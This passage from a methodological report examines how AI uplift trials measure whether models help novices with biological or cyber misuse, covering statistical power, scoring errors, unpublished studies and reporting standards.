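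An invented example shows how much the two kinds of score can differ. Suppose a project has five steps. Without AI, a novice has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the first four steps and a 15% chance at the last and hardest. AI raises the chance at each of the first four to 95%, but its bad advice on the last step lowers the chance there to 8%.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score if each step is tested separately | 67% | 78% |
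| Chance of completing the whole project | 6.1% | 6.5% |

The average rises clearly, while the chance of finishing hardly changes. The actual trials look a little like this. In the RAND trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI supplied basic skills or the motivation to keep going. In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong information about the DNA assembly step.

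Written tests may still be useful for showing what a model knows, and for ruling out danger when it knows very little. The evidence so far does not justify treating a gain on such a test as an estimate of how many more people could complete a project. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties in early 2025, but the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices.

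The comparison is limited because the two studies used models from roughly the same period but differed in almost everything else. Some participants in the computer-based study had experience in testing AI models and writing prompts, while most of those in the laboratory study were undergraduates with four hours of training. Laboratory participants had eight weeks, which gave the control group time to catch up by reading and watching videos, while participants in the computer-based study had at most 13 hours for a task. The laboratory study also used models without the usual filters on dangerous requests, while the computer-based study used models with safeguards in place. If the same people had taken the written tests and then attempted the laboratory tasks, researchers could see whether those who gained on one gained on the other.

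### How quickly a result goes out of date

RAND published its cyber trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported giving the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running models available in April. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND's human participants had eight hours and used chatbots from 2025.

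The trial may have been right about chatbots, which give advice that a person must then carry out. An agent carries out the work itself, including the steps at which novices had been failing. A decision-maker who read the trial in June as evidence about current AI products would have been badly misled.

The follow-up had no novice participants and no control group. The researchers wrote simple prompts that required no real knowledge of cybersecurity, and inferred that anyone able to install the program could do the same. That is reasonable, but it is an inference about novices from tests on an agent. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target system. This is a realistic danger, since a real system may be only partly repaired after an attack, but it means that the later run doesn't measure what the model could do from the start. The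 targets also had no active defenders, which the researchers now think useful tests will need.

There seems to be no published laboratory trial of a 2026 model. The cyber result can't substitute for one, because being able to run commands on a computer doesn't enable an agent to do physical work in a laboratory. But it does suggest that a null result from mid-2025 is poor evidence about current models.

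### What practitioners say about their own studies

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, six of them on biology. Seven of the studies dealt with the worst kinds of misuse by an attacker. All but one were randomized trials. Samples ranged from fewer than 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial that splits 110 people into two equal groups, with 20% succeeding without AI, has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raises success to about 45%.

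Many of the problems they described concern content. Investigators can study only a few of the routes an attacker might take, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on others. Investigators can't recruit the people of greatest interest, so students or professionals stand in for them. It is also unclear which tools the control group should have. For example, search engines now include AI summaries, and the investigators in the computer-based biology study had to make their control group use a search setting that hides them.

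Other problems come from participants' behavior and from changes to the AI product. One interviewee expected complete beginners to gain little from AI until they had learned to use it, perhaps over six months. Another found that a model began refusing requests it had previously accepted after an unannounced update. Control group participants can also get AI much more easily than patients in a drug trial can get the drug. And because people know whether they have AI, their expectations may change how hard they try.

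Interviewees also saw a mismatch between what a study measures and what its readers care about. A trial measures how well people use a model now, but someone deciding whether to release the model wants to know how well people will use it in a few years, after much more practice. One interviewee complained that people often confuse the two.

The practitioners chose which problems to mention, so the absence of a problem from an interview is little evidence that the practitioner hadn't faced it. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, of whom 16 took part, and only one of those worked for an AI company.

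### Developers' trials and unpublished results

The low response from companies matters because developers run their own trials and act on the results. Anthropic tested whether its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

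Under the strict rule, this earns partial credit for consequences because somebody acted on the result. None of the four studies in the table clearly earns that. Full credit would need evidence that the decision was right, for instance that the safeguards stopped people who would otherwise have got dangerous help, or that they didn't block too many legitimate biologists. The account is too brief to code the other sources of validity evidence, but it does mention that earlier uplift studies had samples as small as 8 to 10 people.

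Developers' reports also often leave out details of how a study was run. "It's often very difficult to know what was actually done," one practitioner told Paskov and colleagues about the documents that companies publish with new models. The practitioner couldn't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or did a long planning exercise. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a full description of a dangerous task could help someone do harm. But it makes the trials with the most direct influence on decisions among the hardest to assess.

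Of the 16 studies covered in the interviews, nine had been published, four were under review, and three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. The true share of unpublished studies may well be higher, because the interviewers found people through published work and personal referrals, and people bound by the strictest confidentiality had the most reason to decline.

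In medicine, unpublished studies are often those with disappointing results, so the published record makes treatments look better than they are. Security concerns could reverse this bias in uplift research. Sponsors have the most reason to keep a study secret when it finds that AI is of real help with a dangerous task, so published studies may understate uplift. Small trials that found nothing may also go unpublished because they seem dull, which would have the opposite effect. The findings of the three unpublished studies aren't given in the interviews, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger.

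A code of "absent" describes only the evidence available to outside readers. A company may have checked its graders' agreement or followed up its decisions without reporting it, so the evidence inside the company could be better for a developer's private trial.

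## What would fuller evidence for an uplift study contain?

Suppose an AI developer runs a trial to help decide whether to release a new model without extra safeguards against biological misuse. Over ten days, 120 novices attempt six harmless laboratory tasks, and half of the novices have access to the model. The tasks are to plan an experiment, choose materials, grow bacteria, give the bacteria a gene for a coloured protein, measure the protein, and work out why an earlier experiment failed. The developer claims that the model raises novices' average success rate by less than 10 percentage points, and that a gain this small doesn't call for extra safeguards.

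The 10-point limit is arbitrary, but the developer has to choose some limit before seeing the results, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

### The argument from score to release

In Kane's terms, scoring leads from what participants hand in to a pass or a fail. Randomization lets the developer attribute a difference in passes to the model. Generalization leads to other tasks and other novices, and extrapolation leads to a harmful project carried out by somebody who wants to cause harm. The last inference is that a small gain justifies release. Each step rests on assumptions, and Cook and Hatala's advice is to test the most doubtful ones first. One plausible ranking, from most to least doubtful, is:

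1. A small gain on harmless tasks means a small gain on a harmful project.
2. Malicious users with months to practise would get no more out of the model than the participants did.
3. A gain of less than 10 points is small enough to accept.
4. Other tasks of the same kind would show a similar gain.
5. Participants with access used the model properly, and the control group didn't use AI.
6. Assessors passed the people who succeeded and failed the rest.

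The developer is trying to show that the model provides no gain, so the main concern is errors that would hide one. If participants were unmotivated or never learned to use the model, or if assessors marked carelessly or at random, the two groups would look alike. These faults would favour the developer's conclusion, whereas in a study meant to show that AI helps people they would make that harder. A null result therefore offers little reassurance until the developer has shown that the trial could have detected a gain.

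### An evidence profile for the trial

The costs below are rough guesses in working days. For comparison, the trial itself takes 1,200 days of participants' time.

| Source of evidence | Data to collect | Result that would count against the claim | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Eight specialists compare the tasks with the stages of the harmful activity | The tasks leave out a stage at which AI would probably help most | 16 days |
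| Response process, participants | Two coders read 120 of the 360 sets of chat transcripts | Many participants barely used the model, or used it badly | 15 days |
| Response process, assessors; rater agreement | A second assessor scores a third of the work; assessors also score 100 samples of known quality and explain disagreements | Assessors often fail good work, or make different errors in the two groups | 20 days |
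| Internal structure across tasks | Compare gains and success rates across the six tasks | One task shows a large gain that the average hides | 3 days |
| Relations with participants' traits | Twenty trained biologists attempt the tasks without AI | The biologists fail too, so the conditions may be holding everyone back | 200 days |
| Outcome evidence | Forty participants go on to a harmless 20-day project | AI helps much more on the project than on the tasks | 800 days |
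| Consequences | Decision-makers record their plans before the results and their actions afterwards | They would have released the model whatever the trial found | 10 days |

Without the biologists and the long project, the list comes to 64 days of work. Specialists cost more per day than novices, but most of this evidence is still cheap for anyone already paying for a trial, although the expensive items address the most doubtful assumptions.

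**Choosing tasks.** The specialists should review the tasks before the trial starts, while the developer can still change them. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* describe two compromises that the specialists would have to judge. Investigators can give participants a clear protocol, which tests their manual skills, or give few instructions, which tests whether they can manage a whole task. Investigators can also allow several routes to the same goal, but a laboratory may have the equipment for only one. Many of these practitioners strongly doubted that planning on paper is a good stand-in for a realistic threat.

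Six tasks are a small sample of everything a project might require. If the true gain from using the model varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over six tasks has a standard error of 10/√6, or 4.1 points, from the choice of tasks alone. That makes the average uncertain by about 8 points either way, and recruiting more participants wouldn't reduce this uncertainty.

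Coders could read the transcripts and, for each step that a participant failed, record whether she had asked the model about it, whether the answer was right, and whether she followed it. This would distinguish a model that gives bad advice from one that participants didn't consult.

The transcripts also affect the estimate of the gain. Suppose the AI group's success rate is 6 percentage points higher than the control group's, but the transcripts show that only 60% of the AI group used the model seriously. If access made no difference to the others, the gain among serious users was 6/0.6, or 10 points, which is no longer below the developer's limit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the effect of being given access as the main result, and the effect among people who complied as a check. For a decision about misuse, the effect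 among serious users may be more relevant, because someone determined to cause harm will presumably use the best tool available.

**Recruiting experts.** *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a poorly motivated comparison group sets the standard too low and makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In this trial, unmotivated biologists would also make the tasks look harder than they are. The developer should therefore pay the biologists for good results and report how much time they had. Twenty biologists are enough to show whether skilled people can do the tasks, but not whether AI helps skilled people more than novices. Testing that would require randomizing experts as well. It would also require a larger sample, because comparing effects between groups takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect, according to *Principles and Guidelines*.

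In the follow-up, 40 participants, 20 from each group, would take on a longer project. Starting with an empty bench and a budget, they would have to get bacteria to make a protein that the trial didn't cover. Those who had the model in the trial would keep it. The developer would then check whether people with higher task scores got further.

The check has to be done separately in each group, since a score obtained with AI may mean something different from the same score without it. With twenty people in a group, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.07 to 0.77. The follow-up could therefore reveal a serious mismatch between the tasks and the project, but it couldn't show that the relation between them is equally strong in both groups.

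**Recording decisions.** One practitioner interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggested asking decision-makers and specialists, before a trial begins, how well its tasks represent real-world ones, and registering in advance what the results would imply for the real world. The developer could also ask the people responsible for the release to write down what they would do after a gain of 0, 5, 10 or 20 points. If their answer is the same for every gain, the trial can't inform the release, and the developer can save the money. Six months later, somebody should compare what they did with what they wrote, and check whether any safeguards they added stopped misuse or mostly obstructed legitimate biologists.

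### How scoring errors hide a gain

Scoring errors shrink the measured difference between the groups. If assessors in both groups pass 90% of true successes (a sensitivity of 0.90) and fail 95% of true failures (a specificity of 0.95), the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.85. A true gain of 20 percentage points therefore shrinks to 17. For example, if 10% of the control group and 30% of the AI group truly succeed, assessors will pass 13.5% of the control group and 30.5% of the AI group.

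The three-point loss lowers the chance of detecting this gain on a single task from about 88% to 74%, with 60 people in each group and a one-sided test at the 5% level. The errors would also make a true gain of 11.8 points appear as 10, so a model could exceed the developer's limit and still be released.

An investigator who knows the two error rates can correct for them by dividing the observed difference by 0.85. Double scoring doesn't reveal these rates, because two assessors can make the same mistake. The profile therefore includes 100 samples of known quality, 50 good and 50 bad, which staff would prepare and mix in with participants' work. The developer could then estimate the sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points and the specificity to within about 6.

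Errors that differ between groups are more serious because they can produce an apparent gain when there is no real one. Suppose that 10% of each group truly succeed at a written task and assessors pass 90% of those successes, but fluent prose leads them to also pass 15% of the failures in the AI group and only 5% of those in the control group. Assessors would pass 22.5% of the AI group and 13.5% of the control group, an apparent gain of 9 points. If assessors were instead stricter with work that sounds like a chatbot, their bias would hide a real gain. The staff's samples should therefore include some work that imitates each group's style.

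### What a null result can rule out

Hong and colleagues had about 76 people in each group, and 6.6% of their control group completed the core sequence of tasks. Suppose another trial has the same group size and control rate, and uses a one-sided test at the 5% level. Such a test would wrongly report a gain one time in twenty if AI made no difference. The chance of detecting a true rise from *p*₀ to *p*₁ with *n* people in each group is approximately

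power = Φ((p₁ − p₀)/√[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))/n] − 1.645)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For a rise to 20%, the difference is 0.134 and its standard error is 0.054. Dividing gives 2.48, subtracting 1.645 leaves 0.84, and the power is 80%.

| True success rate with AI | Chance that the trial detects the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 19% |
| 13.2% (double the control rate) | 39% |
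| 15% | 52% |
| 20% (about triple) | 80% |
| 25% | 94% |

These figures are optimistic because the bell curve is a poor approximation when only a handful of people succeed. With an exact test, the success rate would have to rise to roughly 22% to give the same power.

A trial of this size would usually detect an effect if AI tripled the success rate, but it would miss a doubling about six times in ten. A developer who reported only that the trial "found no significant uplift" would give readers much more reassurance than the test supports.

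Power describes a trial before anyone has seen the data, so once there are results, the interval around them is a better guide to what the trial has ruled out. For the core sequence in the trial by Hong and colleagues, an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. That offers some reassurance to somebody who would accept a gain of up to 10 points, at least for novices like these using the models of the time, but not to somebody whose limit is 5 points. A gain of 7 points would also double the control group's rate, so the same result can look reassuring in percentage points but worrying as a ratio.

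*Principles and Guidelines* suggests considering an equivalence test when investigators expect little or no effect. In the one-sided version that fits this decision, the developer has to show that the gain is below a limit *m*, so a small or sloppy trial no longer produces a reassuring result by default. If AI truly makes no difference, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is approximately

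n = 6.18 × 2p₀(1 − p₀)/m²

With a control rate of 6.6%, halving the limit from 10 percentage points to 5 quadruples the number of people needed per group, from about 76 to about 305.

By this standard, the invented trial is too small to support its claim. If novices succeed at each task 30% of the time and success on one task correlates at 0.3 with success on another, the trial would need about 108 people per group to show that the average gain is below 10 points. With 60 per group, it could be expected to rule out only gains above about 13 points, even before allowing for scoring errors or the choice of tasks. The developer would have to recruit nearly 100 more people or justify a higher limit.

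### What existing guidance covers

Three publications offer guidance relevant to uplift studies, but their purposes differ. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which test a model without human participants. *Principles and Guidelines*, from May 2026, contains 33 guidelines for designing and reporting randomized trials. Paskov and colleagues collected nine kinds of solution from practitioners and present them as options with drawbacks, not recommendations.

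| Source of evidence | *STREAM (ChemBio)* | *Principles and Guidelines* | Solutions in Paskov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Covered: the threat, why the test suits it, a sample question | Partly: clear outcomes; scoring rules checked against expert judgement | Covered: shared tasks chosen with specialists |
| Response process, participants | Omitted, except for effort in human comparison groups | Covered: thinking aloud, activity logs, interviews | Partly: chat logs, monitoring of the control group |
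| Response process, assessors | Partly: training, instructions, important disagreements | Partly: blinding, calibration, checks that standards don't drift | Omitted |
| Internal structure | Partly: agreement between graders | Covered: agreement, repeat testing, consistency across items | Partly: several measures for each task |
| Relations with participants' traits | Partly: expert comparison groups | Covered: skill and AI experience, measured before randomization | Partly: AI experience |
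| Outcome evidence | Omitted | Omitted | Partly: studies of phased product launches |
| Consequences | Partly: what the developer concluded and did | Partly: harms to participants; a meaningful effect defined in advance | Partly: implications registered in advance |

The row for outcome evidence is the weakest. Investigators could follow all 33 of the May 2026 guidelines without ever comparing a participant's score with what that person can do outside the trial. One of the document's model sentences for describing a valid measure mentions "criterion" evidence, but collecting it is not one of the guidelines.

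*STREAM (ChemBio)* is most useful at the end of the chain, where the medical literature is weakest. Developers who follow it state which results would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this beforehand, how long their safety team had to consider the results, and whether anyone disagreed. One invented example in the standard lists five warning signs, any three of which would raise a model's risk level, including a gain of at least 30 percentage points in novices' success rate. The example shows how to write such a rule and how much the choice of threshold matters. A model that raised novices' success rate from 7% to 35%, a fivefold increase, would not trigger that warning.

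The standard measures how well a developer reports a test, so a badly designed test can receive the top score. Its creators caution that the criteria are not sufficient for uplift studies, and they offer only preliminary advice on those. A developer could still use the criteria on decisions almost unchanged in an uplift study.

The May 2026 guidelines are the most complete on how participants and assessors work. They call for minimum agreement between assessors, such as an intraclass correlation above 0.70, and for pilot tests in which people think aloud to show whether they understand the instructions. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

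One of the guidelines' rules is a poor fit for decisions about misuse. For new claims about AI's effects, they set the threshold for statistical significance at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to prevent false positives in a young field. In the example with 76 people per group, a two-sided test at that threshold would have 80% power only for a rise to about 28%. In a release decision, missing a real effect may be a worse mistake than reporting a false one. The guidelines partly make up for this by calling for estimates with intervals, which don't depend on the threshold.

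They would also require much larger trials. For investigators with no better information, they suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of that size at the 0.005 threshold with 80% power takes roughly 330 to 590 people, whereas the median study in the interviews had 110.

The practitioners' solutions are strongest on keeping the two groups' access to AI different. They suggest lending participants restricted laptops, keeping the groups physically apart, and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Paskov and colleagues left statistical questions such as sample size out of their classification because practitioners' problems were mostly about other things. They also point out that realism and control conflict. Rewards for success make participants try harder, as real attackers would, but also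 give the control group a reason to cheat.

Shared task libraries could make several rows of the profile cheaper to complete, because organisations that developed tasks together could pay once for the specialists' review, the trained biologists and the samples of known quality. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge the risk that researchers settle on what is easy to measure. Published tasks could also end up in the training data of later models, so part of any library would have to stay private.

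### Substitutes for evidence from real attacks

Investigators can't test the most doubtful assumption directly under any version of the profile, because real attacks can't serve as a criterion, so they can only use substitute criteria.

The harmless project is the best of these, because people have to produce something real over several weeks. Even so, a strong correlation between task scores and success on the project says less about a harmful project than it seems to. Suppose that task scores correlate at 0.7 with success on the harmless project, and that this success would correlate at 0.7 with success on a harmful one. If the harmless project captures everything that the task scores and the harmful project have in common, task scores would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, with harmful success. Without that assumption, the lowest possible correlation is

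0.7 × 0.7 − √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.7²)] = −0.02

and the highest is 1. Two strong links are thus compatible with no relation at all between the tasks and the harmful project. That extreme is unlikely when all three draw on the same laboratory skills, but only judgement supports this, because nobody can measure the second link.

Specialists' opinions are another substitute. In an example in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, eight biosecurity experts agree over several rounds on which test scores would be worrying. Such a panel can set a limit when there is no better basis for one. But a consensus of specialists can be far from the truth, as the virologists' forecasts for the trial by Hong and colleagues were.

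A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed using phased product launches. Companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once, and if capacity or geography decides who gets it first, researchers can compare early and late users at little extra cost. A developer might learn this way whether student laboratory projects succeed more often with a new model. Such results would be valuable for checking the trial's tasks because they come from real work outside the trial. But they would come from ordinary users doing legitimate work with safeguards in place, and researchers would get them only after the release that the trial was supposed to inform.

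These substitutes have different faults, so agreement between them would be more persuasive than any one result. Paskov and colleagues likewise conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs.

### Details that investigators can't publish

Some of the evidence in the profile would be dangerous to publish if the trial more closely resembled a real threat. For instance, a specialist's list of missing stages might help someone plan an attack, and transcripts might contain the advice that worked.

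*STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to leave out sensitive details if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in their report. The interviewed practitioners proposed a similar arrangement, in which different readers get different levels of detail and an advisory board judges the risks of publication.

Readers then have to rely on the independent body's judgement instead of their own. A list of what the body checked and what it found wrong could be quite informative to them, while a statement that it "reviewed the evaluation" is nearly useless. The body must also be independent enough to criticize the developer. One practitioner said contracts can guarantee researchers' right to publish, but according to Paskov and colleagues, researchers who depend on a developer may not be able to negotiate such terms.

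A developer could keep every task confidential and still publish the agreement between assessors, their error rates, the share of participants who used the model seriously, the biologists' success rate and the limit chosen in advance. This information would seldom help an attacker, so the need for secrecy rarely justifies omitting it.

### Models that change before the follow-up ends

The hypothetical trial and its follow-up would take months. Developers can keep the model version unchanged for that period, as the practitioners proposed, so that all participants use the same system. This protects the comparison between the groups, but the result can still become outdated.

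Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers predict how much better people will get at using a model in the three to six months after release. If they publish the model's weights, they also forecast 12 to 24 months ahead. These forecasts make the assumption explicit and let others check it later, but they are still guesses by a company with an interest in the answer.

The developer could also use the coded transcripts for a smaller check, by asking the new model the questions on which the old one gave bad advice. If the new model answers most of them correctly, the old null result is no longer very reassuring. If it repeats the mistakes, the old result deserves only slightly more weight, because participants would have asked a better model different follow-up questions and might have got around the obstacle another way.

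Developers also need a fixed point of comparison. If they test each model only against the one before it, small gains can add up to a large one even if no single trial shows a worrying increase. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping an internet-only control group in every trial would help, though the internet also changes.

Some parts of the profile will go out of date sooner than others. The size of the gain applies only to the model tested and the people who used it. The specialists' review and the biologists' results are mainly about the tasks, so they could remain useful for years. The relation between task scores and the longer project may hold for several generations of chatbots that give advice. It would need retesting once participants can hand whole steps to an AI agent, because a high score would then show less about what participants themselves can do at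 a bench.
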